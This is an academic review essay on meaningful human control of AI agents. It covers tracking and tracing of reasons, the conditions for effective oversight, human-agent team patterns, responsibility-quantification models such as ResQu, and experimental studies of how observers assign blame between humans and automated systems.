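The word "reason" can mean a motivating reason, which moves a person to act, or a normative reason, which actually counts in favour of the act. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. This is her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella.

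Researchers who tried to make tracking more precise had mostly described motivating reasons. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, put a driver's reasons on a scale from near to distant. When a car steers right, the nearest reason is the driver's intention to leave the motorway, and more distant ones are the plan to go home and the goal of being rested for work. Veluwenkamp objects that a driver can be wrong at every point on this scale. He also thinks this interpretation misreads Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which tracking comes from. They wanted to explain why addicted people are not in control. An addict responds very well to her cravings but cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

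The difference between motivating and normative reasons would matter to the drone supervisor with the faulty map, who orders a landing on a street he wrongly believes is closed. A drone that tracks his motivating reasons lands there, while one that tracks his normative reasons would have to take account of the people in the street. Veluwenkamp is right that the second drone is better, but someone has to decide what counts as a good reason and build that into the software. The supervisor may then find it harder to overrule the drone when the software is wrong.

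This correction creates a problem for the suggestion, made by proponents of tracking, that the people responsible for an agent are those whose reasons it tracks. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a normative reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a landing would injure a cyclist, then on these theories the supervisor, the engineer and the regulator all have that reason against it. A drone that responds to this reason tracks the reasons of all three, so tracking cannot single out who is responsible.

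Veluwenkamp considers three responses. A defender of the framework could reject those moral theories, but that is a lot to give up for an engineering guideline. The defender could also return to motivating reasons and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The third response, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to let tracking specify only how the agent should behave and let tracing alone determine who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that the objection holds against any account that bases responsibility on tracking alone. It adds that an agent can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track the more distant ones. For example, a drone could land exactly where the supervisor asked and ruin the delivery.

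Tracing seems the better basis for responsibility because it concerns what a person knew and what role they held, which is close to the usual conditions for blame. But it requires only "at least one" such person and does not specify how to divide responsibility among several. Measuring a supervisor's share is a separate problem.

### What the person on duty needs

The person who satisfies the tracing condition might be an engineer who finished work on the agent a year ago, but someone on duty today still has to stop the drone. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what makes that person effective. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and arrive at four conditions.

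| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How a drone supervisor could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a real difference | The stop button is broken |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to avert it | The screen does not show the street below |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | The shift is so dull that no normal person could keep watching |
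| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The supervisor cares only about delivering on time |

A supervisor does not need perfect knowledge to have enough epistemic access. If a drone's motor fails, it is enough to see that it has failed and know which command will bring the drone down safely, even without knowing why it failed. The causal power needed also varies. The supervisor of a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation and report problems to its supplier.

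Sterz and colleagues claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. In their view, effective oversight also requires fitting intentions, which they summarise as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A saboteur who meets the first three conditions is responsible for a crash they cause, but is not an effective overseer. On this account, the changes a deployer makes so that supervisors are more useful also make it fairer to hold them responsible. A deployer who keeps a powerless supervisor does not make the system safer, and the supervisor becomes a "crumple zone" who takes the blame for failures they could not prevent.

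Most real cases are less clear-cut than the equation, because each condition comes in degrees. The Uber driver's monotonous job probably weakened her self-control in this sense, but she could have left her phone in her bag. Her responsibility could then come from that earlier choice, as the drunk driver's does.

The conditions also affect one another. In Faas and colleagues' drone simulation, participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to meet through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers cannot stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

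### Patterns for dividing decisions

A fire brigade that accepts all this still has to decide who chooses what. Researchers describe the options with team design patterns, which are reusable plans for a team's work. A pattern specifies which tasks the person and the agent each perform, who may overrule whom and what they must tell each other. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, compared three:

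- **Decision support.** The agent gives advice and the person makes every decision.
- **Dynamic task allocation.** The agent keeps routine decisions and passes morally sensitive ones to the person, who can change this allocation at any time.
- **Supervised autonomy.** The agent makes every decision according to values that people gave it beforehand. The person watches, and can correct those values before the next round but cannot step in during this one.

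In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a gate under decision support. Under dynamic task allocation, the person is a gate for the sensitive decisions and a switch for the rest. Under supervised autonomy, the person is out of the loop during the task.

Dynamic task allocation is attractive because the agent needs only a modest grasp of morality. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, for example, the agent only has to recognise that a person should decide who gets it. The weakness is that an agent may fail to recognise a moral decision and make it itself, and a busy supervisor may not notice.

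### Seven professionals and a simulated pandemic

To try out the patterns, van der Waa and colleagues built a simulation of a hospital during a pandemic. Seven people with healthcare experience had to send each arriving patient home, to a general ward or to intensive care. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The participants handled 16 patients alone and then worked through the three patterns in the order given above, thinking aloud. One participant missed dynamic task allocation because of a technical fault. They rated the scenario's realism at about 76 out of 100.

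The agent used in the second and third patterns calculated a score for each patient. Severe symptoms earned 3 points, average ones 2 and mild ones 1. Each participant had answered four questions about whether to give priority by age, profession, gender and family situation, and each stated preference raised or lowered a patient's score by 0.25, depending on whether the patient matched it. Patients who scored at least 2.5 qualified for intensive care, and those who scored at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 qualified for the ward. If a participant had stated all four preferences, a severely ill patient who matched none scored 2 and went to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms who matched all four scored 3 and qualified for intensive care. When two patients tied for one bed, the allocating agent left the decision to the human, while the autonomous agent gave the bed to whoever came first.

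Veluwenkamp's objection applies here because the agent tracked what participants had said they valued, which may differ from what ought to count in triage. One participant understood the agent's reasoning but did not always agree with its decisions.

Participants felt most in control with decision support, and five ranked it first. They felt least responsible under supervised autonomy, which six ranked last. Answering the questions gave none of them a sense of control, even though their answers determined what the agent did. Dynamic task allocation fell in between. Participants liked its speed and being able to overrule the agent, but most found it hard to keep an overview because they could no longer use the beds the agent had filled. Their average agreement that they felt responsible for the patients' well-being was 4.16 out of 5 under dynamic task allocation, compared with 4.58 under decision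 support.

That difference means little with so few people, and everyone met the patterns in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison. The interviews are more informative, partly because they show that feeling in control does not reliably indicate having control. With decision support, participants felt fully in charge, but many changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them. The agent's advice came from the choices of ten non-experts, but participants took it to represent the judgment of other doctors, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

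The agents could explain how confident they were, which features of a patient had mattered and why they preferred one option to another. Participants hardly used these explanations. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients, and another ignored them, assuming that the agent spoke for other doctors. Those who read one usually did so because they disagreed with the agent. Afterwards they all called the explanations useful, and several asked for pictures instead of text.

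### A burning building with fourteen offices

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) ran a larger experiment on dynamic task allocation, using a task modelled on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its robot. A robot searched a two-dimensional grid of 14 offices for fires and victims while a participant supervised it through buttons and a message window. The building would collapse after 150 simulated minutes, equal to 15 minutes in real time.

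Four kinds of decision could arise: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured person.

The agent had to predict how morally sensitive each decision was. Expert firefighters first named the features that mattered, such as the number of victims and the temperature. Then 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of varied versions of the four decisions on a scale from 0 to 6, and the researchers fitted a linear formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. The raters also reported how comfortable they would be with an agent making the decision. On average, they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2.

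Verhagen and colleagues built two agents with thresholds on either side of this point. The low-autonomy agent passed decisions with a predicted sensitivity above 3.5 to the person, and the high-autonomy agent passed on only those above 5.0. All 72 participants worked with both agents. The researchers also split the participants into three groups that received different explanations. Every message described the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and the resulting allocation. One group saw only this, the second also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and the third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

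### One decision, step by step

Suppose the robot finds a critically injured woman with 30 minutes left before the building collapses. The temperature is above the safety threshold and the fire started in the next office. Should firefighters go in for her? For this kind of decision the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here M is the moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes left. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if she is far from it.

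1. **The agent reads the situation.** R is 30, T is 0 and D is 1.
2. **It predicts the sensitivity.** M = 6.47 − 1.50 − 0 − 0.48 = 4.49.
3. **It compares the result with its threshold.** The low-autonomy agent passes the decision on, because 4.49 is more than 3.5. The high-autonomy agent keeps it, because 4.49 is less than 5.0.
4. **It announces the allocation.** Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, used a version of the same simulation and gives the wording. An agent that keeps a decision says that the predicted sensitivity is below its threshold and that the person can still take over. An agent that passes one on asks the person to decide and tells them to take as much time as they need.
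5. **It adds any further explanation.** One group would see how far the time, the temperature and the distance had each moved the prediction from its average. Another would see what might go well or badly if the firefighters went in or stayed out.
6. **The supervisor accepts the allocation or changes it.** Whoever ends up with the decision then makes it.

Given the heat and the fire in this case, the low-autonomy agent would hand over this decision once fewer than about 50 minutes remained, and the high-autonomy agent would do so only below about 20. Between about 36 and 20 minutes, the high-autonomy agent keeps a decision that the surveyed people would, on average, be uncomfortable leaving to it. The supervisor has to notice this and step in.

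### Trust, control and taking over

When the high-autonomy agent kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, the participants supervising it took over only 27% of the time on average. Just over half of the participants noticed any difference between the agents, although one had handed them 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. This casts doubt on whether the tracing condition was met, since people who miss such a large difference do not understand the agent they are supervising very well.

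Participants trusted the low-autonomy agent more on moral grounds, rating it 5.8 out of 7 against 5.4 for the more autonomous agent. Their ratings of the two agents' competence did not differ significantly. They also reported more agreement with the low-autonomy agent's allocations and overruled it less often. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to a more autonomous agent. The agreement results support this, but the direct evidence on preference is weaker. Of the 38 people who noticed a difference between the agents, 22 preferred the low-autonomy agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference.

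The researchers measured meaningful human control with five scores: how much control people felt they had, how well they followed the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened at the right times, and how they rated their own and the agent's moral responsibility. They used the lowest of the five as the overall score, reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. Participants averaged 51% with the low-autonomy agent and 47% with the high-autonomy agent. The lowest score was most often the one for understanding the agent.

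The difference is statistically significant but small, and the scoring may account for some of it. Failing to take over a decision at 4.2 or above counted as an error, and only supervisors of the high-autonomy agent could make this error, because the low-autonomy agent never kept such decisions. The result is still fair in one sense, because the low-autonomy agent spares people a task they are bad at. But that agent also gave its supervisors more to do, and they more often felt that operational control was what they lacked most.

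Explanations had a narrower effect. People who saw possible consequences overruled the agent more often than the other two groups, mainly by taking decisions for themselves. With the high-autonomy agent, they did this more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, but the other groups did not. This suggests that people who saw consequences took over the right decisions rather than simply interfering more. However, the overall association between the kind of explanation and what people did was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1).

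The explanations had no significant effect on trust, reported agreement with the agent or the overall control score. Verhagen and colleagues nevertheless write that people take on greater moral responsibility when an agent explains consequences. They observed people taking on more decisions, which is only part of that claim. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had seen consequences cited human control and responsibility five times as a reason for taking over, those who had seen the feature chart cited it four times, and those without extra information never did. Extra information of either kind may therefore bring responsibility to mind, and a list of possible disasters may also simply alarm people.

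The firefighting explanations changed behaviour, which is notable given how little the triage professionals used theirs. They were visual and arrived with the decision they concerned, which may have helped, though no experiment has isolated this effect. Pandeva found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction between 20 people given general rules about when the agent would pass on a decision and 20 given the usual explanations of individual decisions.

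### From the grid to the fire station

The participants were not firefighters. Verhagen and colleagues recruited them from their university and personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were under 35. Professional firefighters might notice sooner that the agent was making a dangerous decision itself, or might be more used to deferring to equipment. No firefighter could die in the simulation either, because those sent into excessive danger always turned back. People whose decisions could kill a colleague might take over more often, or might prefer to leave the decision to the robot.

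A more basic doubt about the threshold of 4.2 is that it marks when ordinary people feel uneasy about an agent deciding, and their unease is not necessarily a good reason for a human to decide. The researchers acknowledge that no objectively correct threshold exists. A fire brigade could set its own, but would have to justify it by the results for victims and firefighters as well as by how people feel.

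Self-reports are a further weakness, since two of the five control scores rely on them and the triage study showed that a sense of control can be misleading. Researchers on partially automated driving have begun to check self-reports against behaviour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measures of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires and drivers' own accounts of the experience.

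Verhagen's 2026 dissertation brings the work closer to practice with TEAMS, a system for a real firefighting robot. The robot proposes where to go next, explains why and drives there by itself. Verhagen says TEAMS still needs better software, further refinement with users and training for the people who work with it. Because TEAMS automates navigation, it does not yet test whether a robot on a real site can recognise a moral decision and hand it over to a person in time.

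The dissertation also reports early evidence that people judge an agent's trustworthiness more accurately when they carry out actions jointly with it. If later studies confirm this, a strict division of decisions may give supervisors less chance to learn when to overrule the robot, because they never share the routine work with it.

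## Measuring how much the supervisor contributed to an outcome

A supervisor can have a duty to watch an agent and full authority to overrule it, and still make almost no difference to what the team does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring the supervisor's share of causal responsibility as a number between 0 and 1. The number depends on how well an outsider who knew everything the agent had sensed, concluded and recommended could predict the team's action. The share is 0 if the outsider could predict the action perfectly, because the supervisor then added nothing, and 1 if the knowledge would not help at all.

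### Entropy and the four stages

The formula uses entropy, a measure from information theory of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and one that lands heads 95% of the time has about 0.29 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one thing that remains, on average, after someone learns another. For example, a good weather forecast leaves little uncertainty about whether it will rain, but learning the result of a coin toss doesn't reduce that uncertainty at all.

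If an outcome Z has possible values z with probabilities p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

and the supervisor's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the team carries out, and the Y terms are everything in the automated part. They come from dividing the team's work into four stages:

1. **Acquiring information.** The drone's sensors measure the wind, the battery charge and so on (Y₁ to Yₘ). The supervisor may see some of the same things and some different ones.
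2. **Analysing it.** Each party works out how probable the possible situations are, for example that the street below is empty. The agent's result is Yₐ.
3. **Choosing an action.** The agent's algorithm selects one (Yₛ), and the supervisor weighs costs and benefits.
4. **Carrying it out.** The system's design determines how the two choices combine into Z. The supervisor may have the last word, or the agent may be able to override them, as in automatic emergency braking.

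Information can also pass between the parties, so the agent's conclusion may become part of the supervisor's evidence. In the simplest arrangement, the agent makes one recommendation, Y, and the supervisor decides. The share is then H(Z|Y)/H(Z), which also equals [H(Z,Y) − H(Y)]/H(Z). (Several of Douer and Meyer's later papers misprint the second form by subtracting the entropy of the human's action instead of the agent's recommendation, which can give a wrong result.)

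### Following the advice 95% of the time

Suppose the drone recommends landing at once in half of all emergencies and staying in the air in the other half. The supervisor follows each recommendation 95% of the time.

1. The team lands in half of the emergencies, so H(Z) = 1 bit.
2. An outsider who knows the recommendation can predict the action with 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29.
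3. The supervisor's share is 0.29/1 = 0.29.

A supervisor who follows the drone 99% of the time has a share of about 0.08, and one who decides independently of it has a share of 1. The share also depends on how often the drone recommends each action. If it recommends landing in only 10% of emergencies, a supervisor who follows it 95% of the time has a share of about 0.49, because the team's action is easier to predict in the first place.

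A high share does not mean good supervision. Suppose the drone recommends each action half the time, as before, and is wrong in 5% of emergencies, equally often in each direction:

| What the supervisor does | Share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 95% |
| Overrules the drone only when it is wrong | 0.29 | 100% |
| Overrules one recommendation in twenty at random | 0.29 | 90.5% |
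| Ignores the drone and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 | 5% |

The formula gives the perceptive supervisor and the random one the same share because it measures how independent their decisions are, not how good they are. It also gives 0 both to a supervisor who checks every recommendation of a flawless drone and always agrees, and to one who approves everything without looking.

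ResQu credits the supervisor with whatever part of the outcome the agent doesn't account for. Douer and Meyer can do this because they assume no noise inside the team. A faulty button that sometimes sent the wrong command would increase the supervisor's share. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) takes the opposite approach to AI-written text. It divides the information a person's input shares with the finished text by the total information in the text, so random variation in the output doesn't count as the person's work.

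Neither ratio measures whether the contribution helped. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) values a signal by how much it could reduce a decision-maker's expected losses if they used it optimally. The paper applies this measure to the signals people get from AI, but a deployer could also apply it to what a supervisor knows, in which case a coin toss would be worth nothing.

### An autonomous weapon

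Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that finds objects, classifies them as targets or non-targets and attacks under human supervision. In their calculation, 20% of the objects are targets. The operator and the automated part each observe a different property of an object, such as its appearance or electromagnetic signature, and neither can be sure what it is. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well each can tell targets from non-targets. It is the distance between the average readings for the two groups, in standard deviations. Douer and Meyer vary it from 0.6 (poor) to 3 (good). They assume that the operator knows how reliable the automated part is and combines the evidence perfectly.

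When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to 0. When the operator is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, the operator's share is nearly 100%. If the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is about 60–80% when both are poor and 40–60% when both are good. It is lower when both are good because a good machine's output is worth relying on.

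These figures assume that the operator and the designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. An operator who considers killing a civilian far worse than the designers do should rely less on the machine's classifications, even if the machine is more sensitive than the operator. With a machine three times as sensitive, the operator's share rises from below 10% to 40–50% when their thresholds for attacking differ by more than a factor of ten. A supervisor can therefore contribute different values as well as better information.

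The calculation gives the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only veto it. The model leaves out time, so its operator always responds before the deadline. If a real operator falls asleep, a weapon that needs approval never fires, but one that fires unless vetoed attacks everything it classifies as a target. This omission may explain why the equal shares seem to contradict Baum and Laux, who think that the human's causal role changes in kind between the two.

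The theory also assumes stable conditions and a record of the team's behaviour long enough to reveal its true probabilities. Conditions are not stable if the drone's maker updates its software every month, or if the supervisor is still learning or getting tired. The weapon calculation also assumes that the operator's observations and the machine's are uncorrelated. A supervisor who sees the street only through the drone's camera will often be misled by the same glare or dirt as the drone, and so has less to add. Douer and Meyer recommend recalculating the share over time and testing how much it changes under different assumptions.

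### Predicted and measured shares

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people contribute as much as they should according to the model. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an automated aid's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. The researchers made the task easy or hard by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid and 100 with an accurate one, and the first 50 in each set were mainly for practice.

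In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two accurate aids. One was set to the same priorities as the students, while the other was set to give so much weight to catching defects that it showed a red light for 80% of the items. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) then repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair, the actor, made the decisions, and the other sat behind and watched.

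| Task and aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak aid | 69% | 77% (81% in the pairs) |
| Hard task, accurate aid | 12% | 46% (43% in the second experiment, 49% in the pairs) |
| Easy task, weak aid | 87% | 85% |
| Easy task, accurate aid | 47% | 60% |
| Hard task, accurate aid with different priorities | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions of the first two experiments, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. The model therefore put the conditions in nearly the right order, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the sizes were right. In all three experiments, the prediction was more than 30 percentage points too low when people had a hard task and an accurate aid. This combination matters most for highly capable agents, which may be much better at the task than the people supervising them.

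The students' extra contribution did not help. An ideal inspector with the hard task and the accurate aid would go against the aid on fewer than 2 in 100 items. The response rates from the pairs imply that the actors went against it on about 15 in 100 and were right on about 81% of all items, while the aid alone would have been right on 87%. Douer and Meyer attribute the extra contribution to people overestimating their own ability.

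People had a fair sense of how much they were contributing. In the first experiment, students with the hard task rated their contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the accurate one. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed.

The students also rated a statement that another person using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with the hard task and the accurate aid gave it 4.3, well above the 2.5 they gave their own contribution. Douer and Meyer put both sets of ratings on a common scale and conclude that people judge others much as they judge themselves, but the two ratings came from different questions. A person may contribute little to a process and still remain responsible for it, and the students may have answered with that in mind.

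The pairs provide a better comparison because actors and observers answered the same questions. Actors rated the human contribution at 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the accurate one, while observers gave 4.2 and 3.1. Observers made less allowance for the quality of the aid, but they did not assign more responsibility overall. Actors were also biased, as they thought the weak aid was worse than they were although the researchers had made the aid and the actors equally sensitive. The participants were engineering students sorting rectangles, so the result is weak evidence of how people assign blame after a death.

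### Judging a single event

ResQu gives an average over many decisions, but an accident inquiry is about one. The model in *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) suits an inquiry better. It defines a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the party's action decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. A party whose action was not a cause has a degree of 0.

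Suppose the supervisor who follows the drone 99% of the time approves a landing that injures a cyclist. The drone would not have landed without approval, so the supervisor's degree of responsibility for this landing is 1, compared with an average share of 0.08. If two supervisors had approved it and either approval would have been enough, each would have a degree of 1/2. The two models are compatible because one measures responsibility for this landing and the other measures how much the supervisor usually affects what the drone does.

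Psychologists have used the idea to study how people divide responsibility within groups. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found that people's judgments depended on how many ways a member's action could become decisive. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, added a second factor, how important a member seemed before anyone acted. A supervisor who has the only stop button seems important in this sense, even if they rarely use it.

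Douer and Meyer object that the 1/(N + 1) model needs a known set of actions and a known outcome, so it is of limited use to a designer comparing systems that haven't been built yet. Their later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), presents two measures for past events. The first is how much of the information behind a decision came from the human, and the second is how reasonable the decision was given that information.

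In their example, a warning system reports a problem. Based on the system's record, the report has a 72% chance of being right, but based on the person's own observation, the chance is only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person dismisses the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. The person's share of the information is 79%, and the decision gets the highest possible reasonableness score, 1. The person therefore contributed most to the bad outcome, even though the decision was reasonable.

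The second score addresses ResQu's failure to tell good judgment from random departures, since a supervisor who overrules sound advice for no reason would score close to 0. But the score depends on the arbitrary units used for payoffs, because it is e raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best one. In the example, dismissing the warning has an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it −8.4, so acting on it scores almost 0. Dividing all the payoffs by ten would raise that score to 0.20. An inquiry could use the score to rank the options, but should not treat it as a precise degree of fault.

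For traffic, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures one party's causal responsibility by how far its movement reduces the actions open to another. A van that swerves and leaves a cyclist nowhere to go would have a large share of the responsibility. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups. This could help when two vans block the same escape route and either one alone would have trapped the cyclist. These measures suit traffic that mixes human-driven and software-driven vehicles, but they don't separate a supervisor's contribution to a vehicle's movement from the agent's.

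### The ruined milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a test outside the laboratory, at an Israeli dairy. When an alert signals that a milk container is empty, an operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and indicates that a full container is empty. An operator who doubts the alert can go and look, which takes 15 minutes.

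An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator remembers the container as full, it is empty 99.8% of the time. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary check costs 750. For an operator who remembers the container as full, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for obeying the alert and 748 for checking. The best policy is always to obey, which makes the operator's ResQu share zero.

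Douer and colleagues had five employees, each with a different job, judge a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held that operator fully responsible, and the production worker largely agreed. The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation.

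The colleagues may have had a better argument when they complained that the operator had not consulted the shift supervisor. The calculation includes only two options, flushing the container or going to look. For an operator with doubts, a call would have been worthwhile if it cost less than about 11 shekels of working time. The probabilities are also averages over all alerts. A full container lasts about four hours, so one filled half an hour earlier was almost certainly not empty, and the shift supervisor knew when it had been filled. Obeying was still sensible if the operator had no reason for doubt, but the share of zero depends on which options and facts the calculation includes.

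### When a small share is an excuse

Douer and Meyer conclude that policies that keep a human in the loop are misleading. They cite the American requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such a rule can turn the operator into a moral crumple zone. They see a choice, as machines improve, between making systems fully autonomous and limiting the automation. Otherwise, people may stay in the loop only to satisfy regulations.

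The first part of this is convincing, because the calculations and the experiments both show that a person can have the final decision and add little or nothing useful. Douer and Meyer also offer ResQu as a measure of meaningful human control, arguing that such control requires some causal responsibility. That makes a share above zero necessary for meaningful control, but it isn't sufficient, because the supervisor who tosses a coin has a share of 1.

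A supervisor with a small share can still have a lot of moral responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* describes causal responsibility as a necessary condition for legal responsibility, so a court that took a ResQu share of zero literally might excuse the dairy operator altogether. But the operator did cause the loss in the ordinary sense, because the milk would have been fine if nobody had pressed the button. Chockler and Halpern say that their own definition of blame leaves out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgments need. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers adds a knowledge condition to the causal one. A supervisor who knows that a landing will injure someone and approves it anyway is fully to blame, even if they have agreed with the drone a thousand times before.

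A small share can also result from negligence. A supervisor who approves everything because they are watching television has a share of zero, but that should not excuse them. It helps to compare a supervisor's share with the share a competent person could have in the same job. If a competent person's share would be 50%, then 5% suggests neglect. If it would also be 5%, the supervisor could contribute little in that job, and any blame should probably go to whoever designed it.

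A small average share also does not mean that the supervisor is useless, because entropy does not account for stakes. Suppose an operator overrules a weapon in one case out of a hundred, and each time prevents an attack on people who are surrendering. If the weapon recommends attacking half the time, the operator's share is only about 0.07. Removing that operator would be a serious mistake, but the ResQu value does not reflect this.

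A deployer should therefore check whether supervisors have information or judgment that the agent lacks, and whether they can act on it. For agents that write software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that if a role lacks the authority, information, tools or time to intervene, the organisation can move the responsibility to the role that has them.

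## Whom observers blame when a person and an agent fail together

Five dairy employees judging one case of ruined milk are too few to show how observers usually divide blame. Psychologists study this by having hundreds of participants read vignettes, which are short invented stories, and rate the people and machines involved. In some experiments participants blame the human more than the machine, and in others they blame the machine more. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the stories describe and what the researchers ask.

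### When both drivers fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes crashes in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver steers, while the secondary driver monitors and is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. A person supervising Tesla's Autopilot is a secondary driver, and so is Toyota's Guardian, a machine that supervises a human driver.

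In a "missed intervention", the primary driver stays on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver steers into the pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. When a driver was a machine, they rated either the car or the company behind it.

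After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first experiment, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver was human. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, participants rated humans higher than machines in all five experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Material | Extra points for the human |
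|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Four pairings of human and machine drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | One human and one machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | The choice is between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | The story looks like a newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | As in 4, with a nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues point out that the direction was the same in 82% of the demographic groups in the last experiment. The tendency therefore seems widespread, but the best sample also produced the smallest gap. The researchers worry that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers are at fault. A difference of under three points only weakly supports this worry, and studies with mock jurors test it more directly.

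People evidently blame a machine less when a human shares the driving. A machine that was the primary driver received 57 points of blame when a human was monitoring it and 68 when another machine was, although it behaved identically in both cases. In the second experiment, a machine driving alone received 76. This only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone, because these comparisons don't show whether people also blame a human more for having a machine as a partner.

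### Excuses that people accept

Observers are less lenient toward a machine that drives alone. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, in which every crash involved one driver, either a person or an automated system. Overall, participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistake, though the differences were small and the second experiment was inconclusive for simple situations.

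The researchers also varied the situation. Most people handle the simple situations without mistakes, while the complex ones added further difficulties. Novel ones called for a decision that training would not have covered, such as illegally crossing the central line to pass a stationary vehicle. People accepted a difficult situation as an excuse in the second experiment, where drivers of both kinds received an average of about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

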